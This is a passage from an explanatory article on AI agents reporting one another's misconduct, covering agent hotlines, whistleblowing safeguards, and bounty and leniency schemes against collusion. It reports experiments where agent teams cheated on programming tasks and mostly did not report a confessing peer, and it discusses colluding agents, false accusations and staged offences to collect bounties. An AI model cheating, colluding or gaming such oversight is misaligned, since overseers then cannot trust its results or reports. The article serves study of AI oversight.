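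Unequal reporting also distorts what the platform learns about cheating. Every team of GPT-5.6 Sol agents cheated and none reported Agent 4, so a platform that judged teams by the number of reports would rank these among its best behaved. And if one family of models files most of the reports, its mistakes about what counts as cheating will affect whom the platform investigates.

### Two hotlines for agents

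An agent that decides to report a cheating peer may have nobody suitable to tell, especially if its user benefits from the cheating. In September 2026, researchers launched two hotlines that agents can use to report one another, in response to what Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) calls "a series of incidents".

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, created the AI Contact Hotline so that agents with very limited internet access can send reports to human researchers. His forum profile lists the hotline as the way for AIs to contact him and asks everyone else not to use it.

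The other service, the AI Agent Hotline, is for agents with full internet access. It accepts reports from both people and agents, and the sender can choose to make a report public. Developers can also copy instructions that tell their agents to immediately report credible signs of unauthorised access, security breaches or misused passwords. These instructions may matter more than the hotline, because agents can't use it unless they know it exists.

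Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline* counts three reports from agents so far, two of them about an incident at Hugging Face. An agent could also report an incident it had only read about, so the researchers who receive the reports have to find out what the agent witnessed. Unlike a platform, they can't ban anyone, so even if they believe a report, they have to persuade whoever runs the accused agent to act.

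Another proposal would have companies do the reporting. More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, want participating companies to disclose certain mishaps involving AI agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026). Such records could help researchers check what an agent told a hotline. But a company can disclose only the mishaps it notices, and it has an interest in playing down its own failures.

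### Would agents learn to distrust one another?

Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, objects to training agents to watch and report one another constantly. He thinks this risks creating a model of total automated surveillance and would rather developers build positive models of cooperation, according to Vesti.bg's *Бунтът на алгоритмите*. *Les agents d'IA disposent désormais de plateformes sur lesquelles faire des dénonciations* reports that critics online have compared the hotlines to the Stasi, the East German secret police.

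Samu and Takács's players trusted one another least when they could ask for second opinions, which is some evidence for the worry about distrust. Secrecy could make distrust worse. The Ju/'hoansi criticise one another all the time, but usually where the offender can hear and answer back, whereas an agent accused through a hotline may never learn what anyone said about it.

Multiplayer.it's *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi* argues that agents may notice harmful behaviour that people miss, and that their reports could speed up investigations. It also cautions that people should verify the reports before trusting them.

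Agents can also report misbehaviour without constantly watching each other. The Claude agents weren't told to monitor anyone and didn't look for offences. They read a confession in a team-wide chat and mentioned it in a report they already had to write. Developers could encourage this kind of reporting without rewarding agents for searching through their peers' work, which seems much closer to what Levine fears.

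His alternative also has some support. In the programming teams, the honest message lowered cheating by 7.2 percentage points, while the confession raised it by only 3.3. But nearly all the Gemini agents cheated after reading the honest message, and in the mixed teams cheating was slightly more common with an honest peer than with a silent one (65% compared with 60%, in a small sample). Developers will probably need both good examples and a way to catch agents that ignore them.

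The people whose data the agents handle have more to lose from surveillance than the agents do, since an agent's developer can usually inspect everything it does. A report about an agent may reveal the request of someone who never agreed to share it with a hotline.

### Rules for reporting secrets

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, propose safeguards for reports that break a duty of secrecy. They have not tested the scheme, which is meant for agents that report the company behind them. They call reporting on other agents perhaps the hardest case to argue for, because it is unclear how much one agent learns about another's behaviour.

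An institution would monitor for rule breaches and provide authorised channels for reporting them. An agent would normally report first to the company's compliance staff, and could go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator only if the matter was urgent. The institution could also escalate a case if the company failed to deal with it.

Before protecting a reporter, the institution would check four things:

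- The agent had legitimate access to the information it disclosed.
- Its message alleges serious wrongdoing.
- The allegation is coherent, and reliable evidence doesn't contradict it.
- The agent followed the order of escalation.

The institution would then replace the reporter's name with a pseudonym. Only designated investigators could look up the real name, and the system would log each time they did.

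These checks would filter out careless accusations, but a lie about an unrecorded event could pass. If B falsely accuses A of cheating on Monday and no log exists, no evidence contradicts B. If B's report is honest, a pseudonym wouldn't protect B much, since A knows who else was there. The institution could use the stored names to score reporters for reliability, as Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms do.

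The scheme also fits poorly with the hotlines because, as written, it protects only reports about the producer. An agent that revealed confidential information to a hotline while reporting another agent would be making an unauthorised disclosure, however serious the misconduct. Companies that want their agents to use a hotline would have to change this rule and specify what an agent may reveal.

### Paying witnesses

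Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, address the witness's motive more directly by proposing that platforms set up a bounty pool. The pool would pay an agent that flags suspicious behaviour, such as rivals taking turns to win auctions, if an overseer confirms it. They haven't tested this either.

A bounty must be large enough to make true reports worthwhile without also rewarding false ones. Suppose an overseer upholds 80% of true reports and 10% of false ones, and filing a report costs an agent 0.2. True reports are then worthwhile if the bounty is above 0.25, but so are false ones if it is above 2. If filing is free, even a tiny bounty rewards lying, so the platform must penalise rejected reports. With the same rates of upheld reports, the penalty must exceed a ninth of the bounty to deter liars, but stay below four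 times the bounty so that honest witnesses still report.

Two agents could also stage offences to collect the bounty. If A's fine is 3 and B's bounty is 4, the pair gains 1 every time A cheats and B reports it. Some American bounty schemes for financial misconduct pay informants a share of the fines collected, which keeps the bounty below the fine, so a pair couldn't profit this way.

Idowu and colleagues also suggest leniency for agents that confess, modelled on how regulators treat companies in price-fixing cartels. The first to confess escapes punishment and those that confess later receive smaller reductions, so each has a reason to betray the others early. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. Leniency deliberately creates the distrust that Levine warns about, though it is aimed at agents that are already conspiring.

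Idowu and colleagues point out that agents can learn to collude by trial and error without any internal representation of having done so, which means some may not recognise that they have anything to report. They therefore also propose dedicated observers that take no part in the competition and earn rewards only for detecting collusion. Such an observer has no rival to eliminate, but if it earns more for finding more offences, it still has an incentive to exaggerate.

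Payments work only on agents that respond to them, and paying victims for valid complaints did little good in Ng and Shen's marketplace. The Claude agents reported Agent 4 about nine times in ten without payment. Among language-model agents, training may affect which ones report more than bounties do, but nobody in the programming experiment offered a bounty to the models that didn't report.
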